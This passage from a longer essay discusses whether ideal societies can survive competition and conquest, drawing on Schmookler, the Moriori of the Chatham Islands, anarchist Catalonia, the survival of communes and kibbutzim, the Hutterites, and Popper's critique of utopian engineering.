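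The idea of inheritance fits societies less well. A country can reorganise its army within a few years of losing a war, and a conquered people can keep teaching its children the old customs. The Mongols conquered China and were then absorbed into Chinese culture. Schmookler replies that the Mongols were as advanced in warfare as anyone at the time, and that artillery later gave the advantage to settled states. This explains why the Mongols won, but not why they adopted so much from the people they had defeated. People can copy software exactly, so the theory may fit competition among AI systems better.

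Unequal survival is the easiest of the three to measure. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to calculate the share of clans that died out in each 25-year generation. Turchin reports their results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases, 18 per cent of clans died out per generation. Across the ethnic groups studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. If the rate stays constant, a clan's chance of lasting a century is 48 per cent at the median rate, 94 per cent at the lowest and 22 per cent at the highest.

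Clans clearly died often enough for selection to be possible. But extinction favours warlike clans only if peaceful ones die faster, and we cannot tell from these rates alone whether they did. Suppose peaceful clans died at 20 per cent a generation and warlike ones at 13 per cent, and the survivors of both types split equally often to fill the gaps. Warlike clans would then take about 1,300 years to grow from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths. Even if peaceful clans died at the highest rate in the study and warlike ones at the lowest, it would take about 300 years. Schmookler accepts that selection is slow, and that weaker societies may survive beside stronger ones for centuries. A good society that lasted three hundred years would satisfy many people who worry about how long a utopia could last.

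When a clan went extinct, its members also usually survived. Typically the clan lost a war and most of its people went to live with relatives in other clans, presumably taking their habits with them. Turchin points out that whole cultural groups rarely vanished, even though clans often did. War in New Guinea therefore destroyed far more clans than ways of life, and Schmookler's argument depends on ways of life being destroyed.

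### What else competition rewards

Competition can also favour some things utopians value. Charles Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. The modern version of this idea is cultural group selection, in which customs spread because they help the groups that have them. Groups with useful customs may win wars or grow faster. Their neighbours may copy them, or people may leave badly run groups to join them. Copying and migration require no conquest, and a society that treats people well has an advantage in both.

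This is only partly good news for a utopian. Selection between groups favours cooperation among members, but it does not require kindness to outsiders. A tribe can share food generously at home and massacre its neighbours, and its generosity may help make it good at war.

Trade can make peace more profitable than attack. Suppose doves gain 3 each from trading whenever they meet, and refuse to trade with hawks. Doves now earn 5 among themselves, while a lone hawk still earns 4, so even unarmed doves are safe from it. With these payoffs, any gain from trade above 2 is enough. The protection fails if the hawk can seize the profits of trade along with the prize.

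An alliance can work even if it is unreliable. If an ally fights for an attacked dove with probability *q*, and the hawk gets −1 when it does, the hawk earns 4 − 5*q* on average, which is below 2 when *q* is above 2/5. But fighting leaves the ally worse off, so it has the same reason to stay out of the fight that a retaliator has to become a dove.

Conquerors also have to hold what they take. If occupation uses up more than 2 of a prize of 4, the lone hawk does worse than the doves. Schmookler treats this as a real limit on the selection for power. Some peoples welcomed Alexander the Great because he had a reputation for mercy, while Hitler relied on force and provoked resistance all over Europe. The difficulty of occupation protects a society only if its people can resist effectively, and protects it poorly against an invader who wants empty land. A conqueror can also make occupation easier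 by ruling tolerantly, so the threat of resistance may do more to improve how conquerors behave than to keep them away.

Some good institutions may also reduce the number of enemies a society has. Established democracies have fought many wars, but almost never against one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. Immanuel Kant anticipated one explanation in 1795, when he argued that citizens will hesitate to consent to a war they must fight and pay for. This cannot be the whole explanation, since democracies have often attacked non-democratic states. Perhaps democratic governments also find each other's promises easier to believe, or their citizens are reluctant to fight people who govern themselves.

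Sceptics reply that there were few democracies before the twentieth century, and that many democracies were allies against the Soviet Union after 1945, so a common enemy could have kept the peace between them. If the pattern isn't just a result of alliances, each new democracy makes the existing ones safer, and self-government helps a society survive as well as making it better to live in. An island commune can take less comfort from the pattern if its neighbours are dictatorships, or democracies that don't regard it as one.

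### What danger does to a society

Fear of attack can change a society even before an attack happens. Fog (2017), in *Warlike and Peaceful Societies*, points out that fighting is dangerous, so each member of a group would prefer to let the others do it. A strong leader can solve this problem by rewarding the brave and punishing those who refuse, but in peacetime the same leader can exploit everyone. Fog proposes that people therefore evolved to want strict discipline and a powerful leader when they believe their group is in danger, and equality and tolerance when they feel safe. He calls warlike, hierarchical societies "regal" and peaceful, egalitarian ones "kungic", after the !Kung people of southern Africa.

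If Fog is right, the islanders may start to imitate the mainland without deciding to. They hear that soldiers are gathering, and at the next assembly they ask for a commander. A perceived danger has the same effect as a real one, so anyone who wants to be commander has a reason to exaggerate. But Fog also expects a society that becomes secure to grow more equal and tolerant again, whereas Schmookler thought that the level of power a society needs to survive keeps rising.

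Fog discusses eighteen non-industrial cultures and compares larger samples statistically. A correlation between danger and hierarchy would fit his theory, but also the reverse explanation, that warlike hierarchies make enemies and so live in more danger. His account of how the psychology evolved is also an inference about a past that nobody can observe.

Schmookler's remedy is to create the security from outside, through a wider political order strong enough to restrain aggressors. Davis, Schmookler and Manes (1985) argued over his diagnosis and this remedy in *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about ‘The Parable of the Tribes’*. John Davis thought that Schmookler underrated cooperation in evolution. Schmookler answered that he had described competition among civilisations, and that competition in nature takes place within a broadly harmonious order. Christoph Manes, an anarchist, wanted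 people to abandon centralised, technological civilisation. Schmookler replied that some people will seek power and abuse it under any arrangement, and that only other power can stop them. He wanted to leave as much power as possible with the separate communities and to limit the centre with checks and balances. But a centre strong enough to stop every aggressive tribe could itself become an aggressor, and people would then have nowhere else to go, as in Wells's world state.

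## What has happened to societies built on a design or on a rule of peace?

Schmookler thought that an aggressive neighbour would destroy a peaceful tribe, absorb it, drive it away or make it copy the aggressor. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands are about the best historical test of this idea, because they had outlawed killing centuries before anyone invaded them.

### The Moriori and Nunuku's law

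Polynesian voyagers settled the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand, sometime between about 1000 and 1500. According to Denise Davis and Māui Solomon's entry on the Moriori in the online encyclopedia Te Ara, tradition holds that tribes on the islands fought until a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade murder and cannibalism. He backed the ban with a curse: "May your bowels rot the day you disobey."

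According to the historical account that the Crown and the Moriori agreed on in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), the Moriori largely honoured the law and ostracised those who broke it. At least 2,000 of them lived on seals, fish, seabirds and the nuts of trees they tended. They chose their chiefs for skills such as fishing or catching birds rather than by birth.

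In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two mainland tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the Chatham Islands to take the land. They had heard that it was attractive and that the Moriori would hardly resist. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* describes two voyages by the same overcrowded ship. The first brought about 470 people on 17 November, most of them sick, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The second brought about 430 more on 5 December. In the eighteen days between the two landings, the Moriori could probably have driven the invaders off quite easily, but they did not yet know they were being invaded.

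The newcomers then walked across the islands claiming land, and killed the few people who resisted. Early in 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki to decide what to do. Solomon, whose ancestors faced the decision, writes that they debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight, and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, urged them to keep Nunuku's law, which the elders regarded as a covenant with their gods. The council chose to offer peace and a share of the land. By some accounts the invaders thought the gathering was a preparation for war. They attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages.

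Māori accounts from the 1870s put the number killed in 1835–36 at about 300, or a sixth of the population. Moriori elders made their own count in 1862, when they petitioned the governor of New Zealand for their land and freedom. They listed 1,663 people who were alive in 1835, leaving out many children whose names nobody could remember. The *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) gives the totals as 226 people killed directly, 1,336 who died later and 101 who survived.

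By the elders' figures, about six in seven deaths came after the killing, under the regime that followed. The conquerors enslaved the survivors, worked them until they collapsed, and forbade them to marry or have children. The elders recorded that many died of *kongenge*, or despair, and diseases brought by Europeans killed others. Fewer than 300 Moriori were left by 1848 and 90 by 1870. In the 1901 census, 31 people identified as Moriori. In the earlier arithmetic of a good society and its successor, defence is worth most in this case because life under the successor was so terrible.

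Fighting might not have saved them. The invaders had muskets and recent experience of war, while no living Moriori had fought a battle. The elders also had a reason to refuse whatever the odds. If the law was what made them Moriori, breaking it would also have ended their society, by making them like their invaders. Their descendants were later proud that no Moriori had killed a Māori. By 2020, about 2,000 people had registered as members of the Moriori trust, and more were coming forward as they learned of their ancestry. A critic can still fairly say that the people who suffered for that principle included children who had no say in it.

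Nunuku's law kept the peace among the Moriori, perhaps for six hundred years. They had created this internal stability themselves, but their external stability was an accident of geography, since the sea kept outsiders away until the first European ship arrived in 1791. Once ships could bring 470 people in three days, the Moriori needed protection that the law did not provide.

A stronger power, Britain, could have protected the islanders. The British Resident in New Zealand warned in 1836 that the expedition would probably end in their "extermination or enslavement", but his superiors did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but appointed no official there until the mid-1850s, and a magistrate did not proclaim the end of slavery until 1863. *Te Manutukutuku* (2001), the newsletter of the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims against the Crown, reports the Tribunal's finding that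 the Crown could feasibly have intervened and that many people died because it did not. In 1870 a Crown court awarded the conquerors more than 97 per cent of the main island, largely because they had conquered it. Schmookler's remedy of a wider political order therefore helps only if those in charge are willing to act and their courts do not reward the aggressor.

### Revolutionary Catalonia

Unlike the Moriori, who had a rule of peace, the anarchists of Catalonia had a design for society and no objection to fighting for it. At a congress in Zaragoza in May 1936, their trade union federation, the CNT, approved an outline of a society of self-governing communes with no state and no private ownership of industry. For defence, the delegates proposed to rely on an armed people, because they regarded a standing army as a great danger to any revolution that could lead to dictatorship.

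They had to try this two months later, when a group of generals rose against the Spanish Republic. In Barcelona, armed workers and loyal police defeated the rising in two days, and the CNT became the strongest force in the city. Workers took over factories, trams, restaurants and barbers' shops. In October the Catalan government made collective ownership compulsory for firms with more than 100 workers. George Orwell, who arrived in December to join a militia, described in *Homage to Catalonia* (1938) a city where waiters treated customers as equals and nobody tipped. Revolutionaries there had also been murdering priests, employers and suspected enemies. Historians estimate that about 8,000 people were killed behind the lines in Catalonia, mostly in the first months of the war.

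The war soon began to change the revolution. The militias had elected their officers and paid all ranks the same, but the government turned them into a regular army, arguing that only a regular army could beat another. The CNT, which opposed all governments, joined the Catalan government in September and the national one in November. These steps are examples of imitation under threat. Each had a plausible military reason, and each took the anarchists further from what they had voted for in Zaragoza.

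The anarchists' allies were dangerous too. The Soviet Union was the Republic's main supplier of arms, which gave the Spanish Communist Party an influence far beyond its original size. The communists wanted a centralised war effort and opposed a social revolution that would frighten small property owners at home or the British and French governments. On 3 May 1937 police tried to take over Barcelona's telephone exchange, which the CNT ran. Several days of street fighting killed some hundreds of people before the CNT's own leaders persuaded their members to stop. In June the government banned the POUM, the small anti-Stalinist party whose militia Orwell had joined. In August the government sent troops into neighbouring Aragon, where they broke up many farming collectives.

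General Franco's army reached Barcelona in January 1939. By then the anarchists' allies had been dismantling the revolution for about twenty months, and Franco destroyed what was left of it. His dictatorship lasted until 1975.

The communists thought that people who made a revolution during a war would lose both the war and the revolution, while the anarchists and the POUM thought that workers fought hard because they had something new to defend. Franco's victory doesn't show which side was right. The Republic lost after adopting the communists' policy, but Germany and Italy were also arming Franco, and Britain and France refused to sell weapons to the Republic. A revolutionary origin does not doom a society, since some revolutionary regimes have won their wars and lasted for decades.

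It is just as hard to tell whether the design would have lasted in peacetime. In *Workers Against Work* (1991), the historian Michael Seidman used factory records to argue that many Barcelona workers kept missing shifts and resisting discipline after the takeover, and that union officials responded with piece rates and stricter rules. That looks like weak internal stability, but the three-year civil war was a poor test of any economic system, because it left the factories short of raw materials, cut them off from markets in the other half of Spain, and required them to supply an army.

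### How often do states die?

Writers return to the Moriori and to Catalonia because the stories are dramatic. Historians have much less to write about a peaceful people whom nobody attacked, so famous cases make conquest look more certain than it is. Counting every society of a given kind, including those with uneventful histories, would correct this bias.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted the deaths of states in *State Death* (2007), treating a state as dead when it lost control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, or nearly a third, and 50 of those deaths were violent. Those most at risk included buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Because a country's location has little to do with how well its people live, this supports Plato's Athenian, who doubted that defeat was evidence of bad institutions.

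Nearly all the violent state deaths happened before 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition led by the United States restored it within months. States have continued to end peacefully, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany that same year. Fazal attributes the decline in violent deaths mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular had an interest in enforcing after the Second World War. If she is right, small states owe much of their safety to an international rule that they could not enforce themselves.

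Such a rule can weaken. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fazal warned that the norm was in danger. Dan Altman had already argued, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020), that conquests had mostly become smaller rather than ended. Governments rarely tried to conquer whole countries, but they still seized smaller pieces of territory, often hoping that the victim would not go to war over them. A utopian community's country is much less likely to vanish than it would have been in 1860, but a community on a small island or in a border valley lives on the kind of territory that governments still take.

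Fazal's 66 state deaths do not include the Moriori or many of the peoples whom European empires absorbed in the nineteenth century, because these peoples had no state that other governments dealt with. Her figures therefore leave out the small, stateless societies that most resemble a utopian experiment, and these were probably conquered more often than the states she counted.

### Communes that close without a conquest

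Hundreds of groups have founded communes in the United States since the seventeenth century, and no foreign army conquered any of them. Their members lived under the protection of American courts and police, sold goods in American markets, and could leave at any time. Their history is therefore good evidence about internal stability and replacement, but it can't show whether a commune would survive among hostile neighbours.

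To find out whether religion helps people cooperate, the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 communes founded in the nineteenth-century United States, 88 religious and 112 secular, in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, against 6 per cent of the secular ones. An earlier study by Karen and Edward Stephan found a similar gap among 143 communes that existed between 1776 and 1900. After ten years, 63 per cent of the religious communes survived, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones.

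One explanation is that members of a religious commune may expect their main reward after death, so they have less reason to leave when the harvest fails. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see within a few years whether they have it. Religious communes may also find it easier to settle who is in charge, because the answer is part of their doctrine.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested another explanation, the costly signalling theory of religion. Every commune has to get people to work for the common good when they could leave the work to others. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a freeloader and 15 to a sincere believer. If the burden of following the commune's rules about food, dress, sex and prayer is 12 a year, the freeloader stays away and the believer still joins. Accepting the rules therefore shows that a member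 is serious, so the others can trust them.

Sosis and Bressler counted the things that 83 of the nineteenth-century communes required members to give up or do, such as abstaining from alcohol and tobacco, dressing alike or limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands on average as secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. Extra demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted. Perhaps believers follow a sacred rule without asking what it is for, while members of secular communes vote to drop a rule that nobody can justify.

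The causation could partly run the other way, since a commune that lasts fifty years has time to accumulate rules and to leave records of them. The theory also implies that the rules that help a commune survive can reduce what believers gain from it. In the example, they cut the believer's gain from 15 to 3. That may be worthwhile if the commune would have collapsed without them, but someone who knew only how long the commune had lasted would not see the loss.

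A later study casts doubt on the role of religion itself. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, used the 1995 and 2000 directories of a network of communal groups to trace 454 communes, and found that 85 had disbanded over the five years. The survival rate was 86 per cent for religious communes and 78 per cent for the rest. Converting each survival figure to the constant yearly closure rate that would produce it makes the three studies easier to compare.

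| Communes studied | Religious, closing per year | Secular, closing per year |
|---|---|---|
| 143 communes, 1776–1900, first 10 years | 4.5% | 16% |
| 200 nineteenth-century communes, first 20 years | 4.6% | 13% |
| 454 modern communes, 1995–2000 | 3.0% | 4.9% |

The modern secular communes look far more stable than the old ones partly because of how they were sampled. Many had already survived their first years, when communes are most likely to fail, before the directory listed them. Bader and colleagues also left out another 96 communes that they could not trace. If all 96 had closed, the share of communes that disbanded in five years would be a third instead of a fifth.

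When Bader and colleagues allowed for other differences between the communes, the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant. Communes that owned all their land, however, had two and a half times the odds of surviving. Larger communes also did better, and each year a commune had already lasted raised its odds by 8 per cent. Joining fees and income sharing, both costly demands of a kind, made no clear difference.

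This does not overturn the nineteenth-century results. Missing answers left 233 communes in that part of the analysis, and the estimate still favoured religious communes, with odds about one and a half times as high, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. The religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion had helped them to reach that age, comparing communes of the same age removes part of its effect.

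The result for land is more useful to a founder than the result for faith, because land can be bought. Red Mountain, a Californian commune, closed after four years when its landlord sold the land. The sale was legal, but it ended the commune just as the two hundred soldiers ended the island commune in the earlier example. Other communities failed because of internal problems. Members of a Colorado farm blamed poor leadership and the lack of any way to settle disputes, and a land trust in California dissolved when its key members became too busy with their families.

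Bader and colleagues distinguish a commune's survival from its success. A commune might close after five years having done everything its members wanted, or having influenced many outsiders, while another might last for fifty because its members have nowhere else to go.

### The kibbutz and the cost of equality

The kibbutz is the largest modern experiment in equal sharing that people were free to leave. Jewish settlers founded the first, Degania, in Ottoman Palestine in 1910, and by the 1980s Israel had about 270, with well over 100,000 residents. Members owned the kibbutz's property together and had the same standard of living whether they managed the factory or washed the dishes.

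Economists see two problems with equal sharing on a kibbutz. People might work less, since they keep so little of what they produce, and the most productive members might leave, since they could earn far more elsewhere. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky tested the second by following individuals between the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. Members with more education and more skilled jobs were more likely to leave. His companion paper, *The Effect of Redistribution on Migration* (2009), found that people who joined had tended to earn less than other Israelis before joining.

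Abramitzky argues that the kibbutzim lasted so long partly because members who left could not take a share of the common property with them. Suppose five members could earn 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 outside and produce the same amounts inside. Equal sharing gives each of them 6. If the houses, the school, the swimming pool and security in old age are worth another 5 to each member, staying is worth 11, so even the member who could earn 10 outside is better off staying.

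If a crisis cuts the value of the common property to 2.5, staying is worth only 8.5, so the best earner leaves. The equal share then falls to 5 and staying is worth 7.5, so the member who could earn 8 leaves too. The share falls again, to 4, and staying is worth 6.5, just enough to keep the other three.

Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily during years of high inflation. When the government stopped the inflation in 1985, real interest rates rose and the kibbutzim could not pay their debts. Living standards fell and many members left, especially the young. Kibbutzim began to charge for meals and electricity, and from the late 1990s many paid members according to the market value of their work, while taxing higher earners to support the rest. By about 2010 roughly three-quarters had given up equal sharing, though those that had stayed rich were more likely to keep it.

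The example also shows why poorer members might vote for such a reform. If each of the original five keeps half of what they earn and pools the other half, the best earner gets 5 from his own work, 3 from the pool and 2.5 from the common property, for a total of 10.5. He therefore stays, and so does everyone else. The poorest member gets 6.5, the same as she would have had under equal sharing after the two best earners left.

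Equality seems to have affected effort too. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy, in *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies and in Returns?* (2014), compared kibbutzim that reformed early with those that reformed later. Teenagers in the first group began to do better at school, presumably because education would now raise their pay.

Whether this counts as failure depends on which part of the design was essential. If it was equal sharing, then most kibbutzim failed, though peacefully and only after the better part of a century. If it was a self-governing community that looks after its weaker members, they have survived, and their population has grown again since the reforms. The members voted for the changes, as the islanders did in the earlier example, but many did so under pressure from the banks.

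The kibbutzim also had help that other communes lacked. The Zionist movement and later the Israeli state gave them land and cheap credit, partly because settlements near the border were useful for defence. Nobody knows how long equal sharing would have lasted without that support, or without the debts.

### The Hutterites

The Hutterites have lasted far longer. They are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only adults and refuse to bear arms. They began to share their property in 1528 in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic. Persecution drove them across central and eastern Europe for the next three centuries. In the 1870s they moved to the Dakota Territory in the United States, where several hundred of them settled in communal colonies.

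Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in *The Social Biology of Very High Fertility Among the Hutterites* (1953) that the communal population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. Women who had finished having children had borne more than ten on average, and few people left. The population grew by about 4 per cent a year, doubling every 16 or 17 years. The birth rate has since fallen a great deal, but there are now around 50,000 Hutterites in more than 500 colonies, mostly on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States.

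The Hutterites manage their growth by dividing their colonies. When a colony reaches roughly 120 to 150 people, it buys land and builds a second set of houses, and half the families move there. This keeps each colony small enough for everyone to know everyone else, so it is hard to avoid work unnoticed. It also provides enough responsible jobs, because each new colony needs its own minister and farm manager. The Shakers, an American sect that also shared property and demanded a great deal of its members, forbade sex. They had several thousand members before the American Civil War and now have only a handful. High demands helped both groups hold together, but only the Hutterites were replacing the people who left or died.

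Growth has also caused the Hutterites trouble with their neighbours. In 1942 the Canadian province of Alberta banned the sale of land to them, and it went on restricting new colonies until the early 1970s. They had moved to Canada because two of their young men died in the United States in 1918 after harsh treatment in military prisons, where they were held for refusing to serve. The Hutterites have survived by repeatedly withdrawing to places that would accept them. This has worked for nearly five centuries, though Schmookler thought it the option least likely to last. But it requires that some country is always willing to let them in, and it is not available to a society that cannot move.

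The Hutterites' long history does not show that sharing property makes a group last. Two other Anabaptist groups, the Gabrielites and the Philippites, also lived communally in Moravia around 1530, and both soon broke up or merged into others. An observer at the time could not have known which of the three would survive. The Hutterites themselves kept their faith without a break but gave up common property more than once for long periods. The most recent lasted about forty years in nineteenth-century Ukraine, before a new generation of believers revived the practice.

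The Hutterites' long survival does not make theirs the best way to live. Colonies usually end formal schooling in the middle teens, only baptised men vote, and anyone who leaves goes with almost nothing. A secular kibbutznik of the 1950s might well have thought this life worse than her own, even if she had known her grandchildren would vote to abolish equal pay. A Hutterite would answer that she was using the wrong measure, since the colony's purpose is to prepare its members for the next world.

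## Does aiming at an ideal society lead to violence?

The founders of the first kibbutz and the first Hutterite communities built their ideal way of life with people who had chosen to join. The philosopher Karl Popper worried instead about planners who want to remake a whole society, including people who would rather be left alone. Popper grew up in Vienna and moved to New Zealand in 1937, as fascism spread in central Europe. There he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, published in 1945 (Kierstead, 2019, *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*). By an open society he meant one whose members are free to criticise their rulers and institutions and can change them without bloodshed. In the ninth chapter he called the opposite approach, remaking a whole society according to a blueprint, utopian engineering.

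### Popper's argument

In *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in 1947 and published the next year, Popper argued that utopian planning leads to violence even when the planners are kind. His reasoning has seven steps.

1. An action is rational only if it makes good use of the available means to some end.
2. The utopian concludes that political action is rational only once people have fixed their ultimate end. They therefore need a blueprint of the ideal state, and another of the path towards it.
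3. Science cannot settle which ultimate end is right.
4. People with rival ideals therefore cannot always resolve their differences by argument. Their quarrels come to resemble religious ones, and each utopian has to win over the others or crush them.
5. The road to an ideal society is long, and the steps along it add up only if the aim stays the same.
6. People's ideas change on the way, especially during great upheaval, and a new aim may make the earlier steps useless.
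7. To keep the aim constant, the planners must suppress rivals and critics, and as far as possible wipe out the memory of other ideals.

Popper accepted the first step, that people need aims to act rationally, but rejected the second. He thought people could judge a policy by its effects on happiness and misery, including its immediate effects, without first deciding where history should end up. The later steps describe what happens to people who accept the second step.

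He used the word "violence" broadly, to cover propaganda and the suppression of criticism as well as the destruction of opponents. A government that shuts down newspapers without shooting anyone would therefore confirm his prediction. Such censorship is bad, but his conclusion is weaker than it would be if "violence" meant only physical force.

*We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) reconstructs a more practical route to dictatorship that Popper also described in *The Open Society*. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time. Their complaints would stop the work, so the planners need enough power to ignore them. The work also outlasts the first leader, and a successor with the same power may prefer a different blueprint and start tearing down what was built. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds two dangers that he saw. Planners who silence their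 critics no longer hear when a policy is failing, and they try to mould people to fit the plan when people don't behave as it requires. Popper's claim that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society is a separate objection.

### Removing evils instead

Popper proposed piecemeal engineering instead. He argued that reformers should pick the most urgent evil in their society, try to persuade others that they can get rid of it, and attack it directly. They can fight poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. They still need blueprints, but only for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or a court of arbitration. If one of these goes wrong, it does limited damage and the reformers can adjust it.

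He also thought that people agree on evils more easily than on ideals. Poor or ill people know what poverty or illness is like, and everyone else can meet them and listen. Nobody has experienced a perfect society, so people can proclaim it but have little to discuss.

Piecemeal reforms can be ambitious. Popper said he had no objection to political ideals as such, and that people had achieved many things once called impossible, such as keeping the peace inside a country without tyranny. He saw no reason why an international court and police force could not keep the peace between countries and stop governments from mistreating minorities. A world police force would be a bigger change than most utopian communes attempted, but Popper allowed it because it would deal with an evil that people already suffer.

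He held that no generation may be sacrificed for later ones, however many people would benefit and however happy they would be. If people accept a miserable life, worth 20 a year, so that their children can have one worth 100, and each later generation does the same for its own children, nobody ever reaches 100.

This shows that the reasoning has no natural stopping point, but some sacrifices do not need repeating. For example, a generation that drains a malarial swamp frees all its descendants from the disease. Popper also argued that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. But the swamp's future victims would be miserable too, and his rule does not clearly forbid hardship now to prevent worse misery later. Many revolutionaries described their aims that way. Popper did say that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next, which would limit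 how far ahead we could make such calculations.

### Do people agree about evils?

The fourth step of Popper's argument does not follow from the third. No experiment can prove that torture is wrong, yet people with very different beliefs agree that it is. Popper thought that argument could help people choose their aims, even though it could not prove them right. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that Popper therefore needs a way to reason about ends as well as means, but that his sharp separation of facts from decisions does not supply one. If people can reason about whether to relieve misery, they can presumably also reason about what a good society would be like.

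People who cannot agree on an ideal can vote, compromise or go their separate ways instead of crushing one another. The fourth step therefore needs the extra assumption that one ideal must govern everybody. Popper could reply that a blueprint for a whole society already contains that assumption, and that a compromise between two blueprints may work worse than either. That reply is fair, but it applies only to utopians who insist on the whole plan.

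People can also be slow to agree about evils. British campaigners formed a society to abolish the slave trade in 1787, and enslaved people in most of the empire did not gain full freedom until 1838. Slavery was a concrete evil, and the people who suffered from it could describe it, but many planters still denied that it was an evil. Parliament overcame their resistance partly by paying slave owners £20 million in compensation, while the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing.

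The British communist philosopher Maurice Cornforth (1968) thought that such bargains explain why reforms look so agreeable. In *The Open Philosophy And The Open Society*, he wrote that politicians of all parties could support public subsidies for new homes as long as the moneylenders still got paid in full. He concluded that reforms are settlements between organised workers who press for change and owners who resist it, not simply the work of reformers who notice an evil and agree to remove it.

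Cornforth is right that people can agree that poverty is bad and then fight bitterly over who should pay to end it. But this does not make Popper's method useless. The compensation was unjust, yet the reform freed hundreds of thousands of people without a civil war, which the United States did not manage. Popper only needs to claim that evils are easier to agree on than ideals. That seems true of famine and epidemics, but much less true of evils that powerful people profit from.

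### Can people change the plan on the way?

Popper feared that if people kept changing their aim, they would travel in circles. How serious this is depends on how much of the earlier work they can still use. Suppose a plan needs fifty years of work, and in each decade there is a one-in-five chance that people change their aim. The plan would take about 103 years on average if every change wasted all the work so far, but about 63 years if a change wasted only that decade's work.

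| Length of plan | Average time if a change wastes everything | Average time if a change wastes one decade |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 103 years | 63 years |
| 100 years | 416 years | 125 years |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate when planners would be most tempted to silence people. Keeping everyone to the original aim would save 316 years in the worst case and only 13 in the mildest. Half of an economy designed to run without money may be useless until somebody builds the other half, whereas a hospital is useful under almost any later plan.

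Small communities have often changed or abandoned a blueprint without violent repression. The French socialist Étienne Cabet described an ideal country, down to its clothes and meals, in his novel *Voyage en Icarie* (1840). Several hundred followers later settled with him in Nauvoo, Illinois. In 1856 they quarrelled over how much power he should have. The majority expelled him, and he moved to St Louis with the members who still supported him. His followers had split over the plan, as Popper would have expected, but the losing side left rather than being executed. The last Icarian community, in Iowa, closed in 1898.

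Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia, has lasted longer. Its founders started it in 1967 with Skinner's *Walden Two* as their model. The community still exists, but its members have given up communal child-rearing and the extra credit for unpopular jobs.

These cases refute the claim that anyone who follows a blueprint must become violent. They are weaker evidence about rebuilding a whole country. Cabet had St Louis to move to, and American courts and police would have dealt with anyone who tried to stop him. People in a country that is being completely rebuilt may have nowhere to go, and their opponents may control the police. Popper's argument therefore applies best to planners who rule people without their agreement to the plan and can stop them from leaving or voting against it.

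### Reforms that fit neither of Popper's categories

Countries have also made very large changes under governments that could lose elections. Alexander thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing single problems and reconstructing everything. Some problems are so entangled that reformers have to tackle them together, an approach he calls multifaceted social engineering. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's Labour government in Britain after 1945.

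He explains the point with a landscape in which height stands for how well a society works. Reformers who only take uphill steps will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one across the valley. Swedish drivers, for example, switched from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967. Switching a few roads at a time would have been worse than either arrangement.

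The comparison also shows why Popper was cautious. Alexander accepts that life may get worse for a while as a society crosses the valley. If there turns out to be no mountain on the other side, the people who lived through that period will have suffered for nothing. Sweden's government knew what to expect from driving on the right because neighbouring countries already did it, but few designers of a new society have such an example.

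Attlee's reforms are good evidence against the last two steps of Popper's argument. Within a few years, his government created the National Health Service, expanded social insurance and took over the coal mines and railways. Voters removed it in 1951. The Conservatives then returned most of the steel industry to private owners but kept the health service. The aim changed, but most of the reforms survived, and nobody had to suppress the opposition. However, Attlee had no detailed picture of a final society to protect, which may have made defeat easier to accept. He was also attacking poverty and disease, as Popper recommended, so Popper could count the reforms as an unusually large amount of piecemeal engineering.

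Plato's *Laws* is harder to classify, although Popper treated Plato as the first great utopian engineer. Kierstead describes the controversy over this attack, in which classicists accused Popper of ignoring Plato's irony and historical setting. The *Laws* does contain a blueprint, specifying the number of households, the limits on wealth and the rules for marriage. But the Athenian who designs the colony calls it a second-best city, because the best would ask too much of human beings. He wants each law to begin with a preamble that persuades citizens to obey, as a good doctor explains a treatment to a patient. He expects the first lawgiver to leave gaps, and gives officials ten years to correct the rules for festivals and dances based on experience. A council reviews the laws and hears from citizens who have studied customs abroad.

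The city is still not an open society. After the ten years, the festival rules can change only if all the officials, the whole people and the oracles agree. Citizens who deny the gods go to prison for at least five years, and those who reoffend face execution. Plato's colony therefore combines a blueprint for a whole society with trial and error, and persuasion with the death penalty. Popper's two categories do not describe this mixture, so a critic has to judge its provisions one at a time, and the one that supports Popper is the provision for execution.

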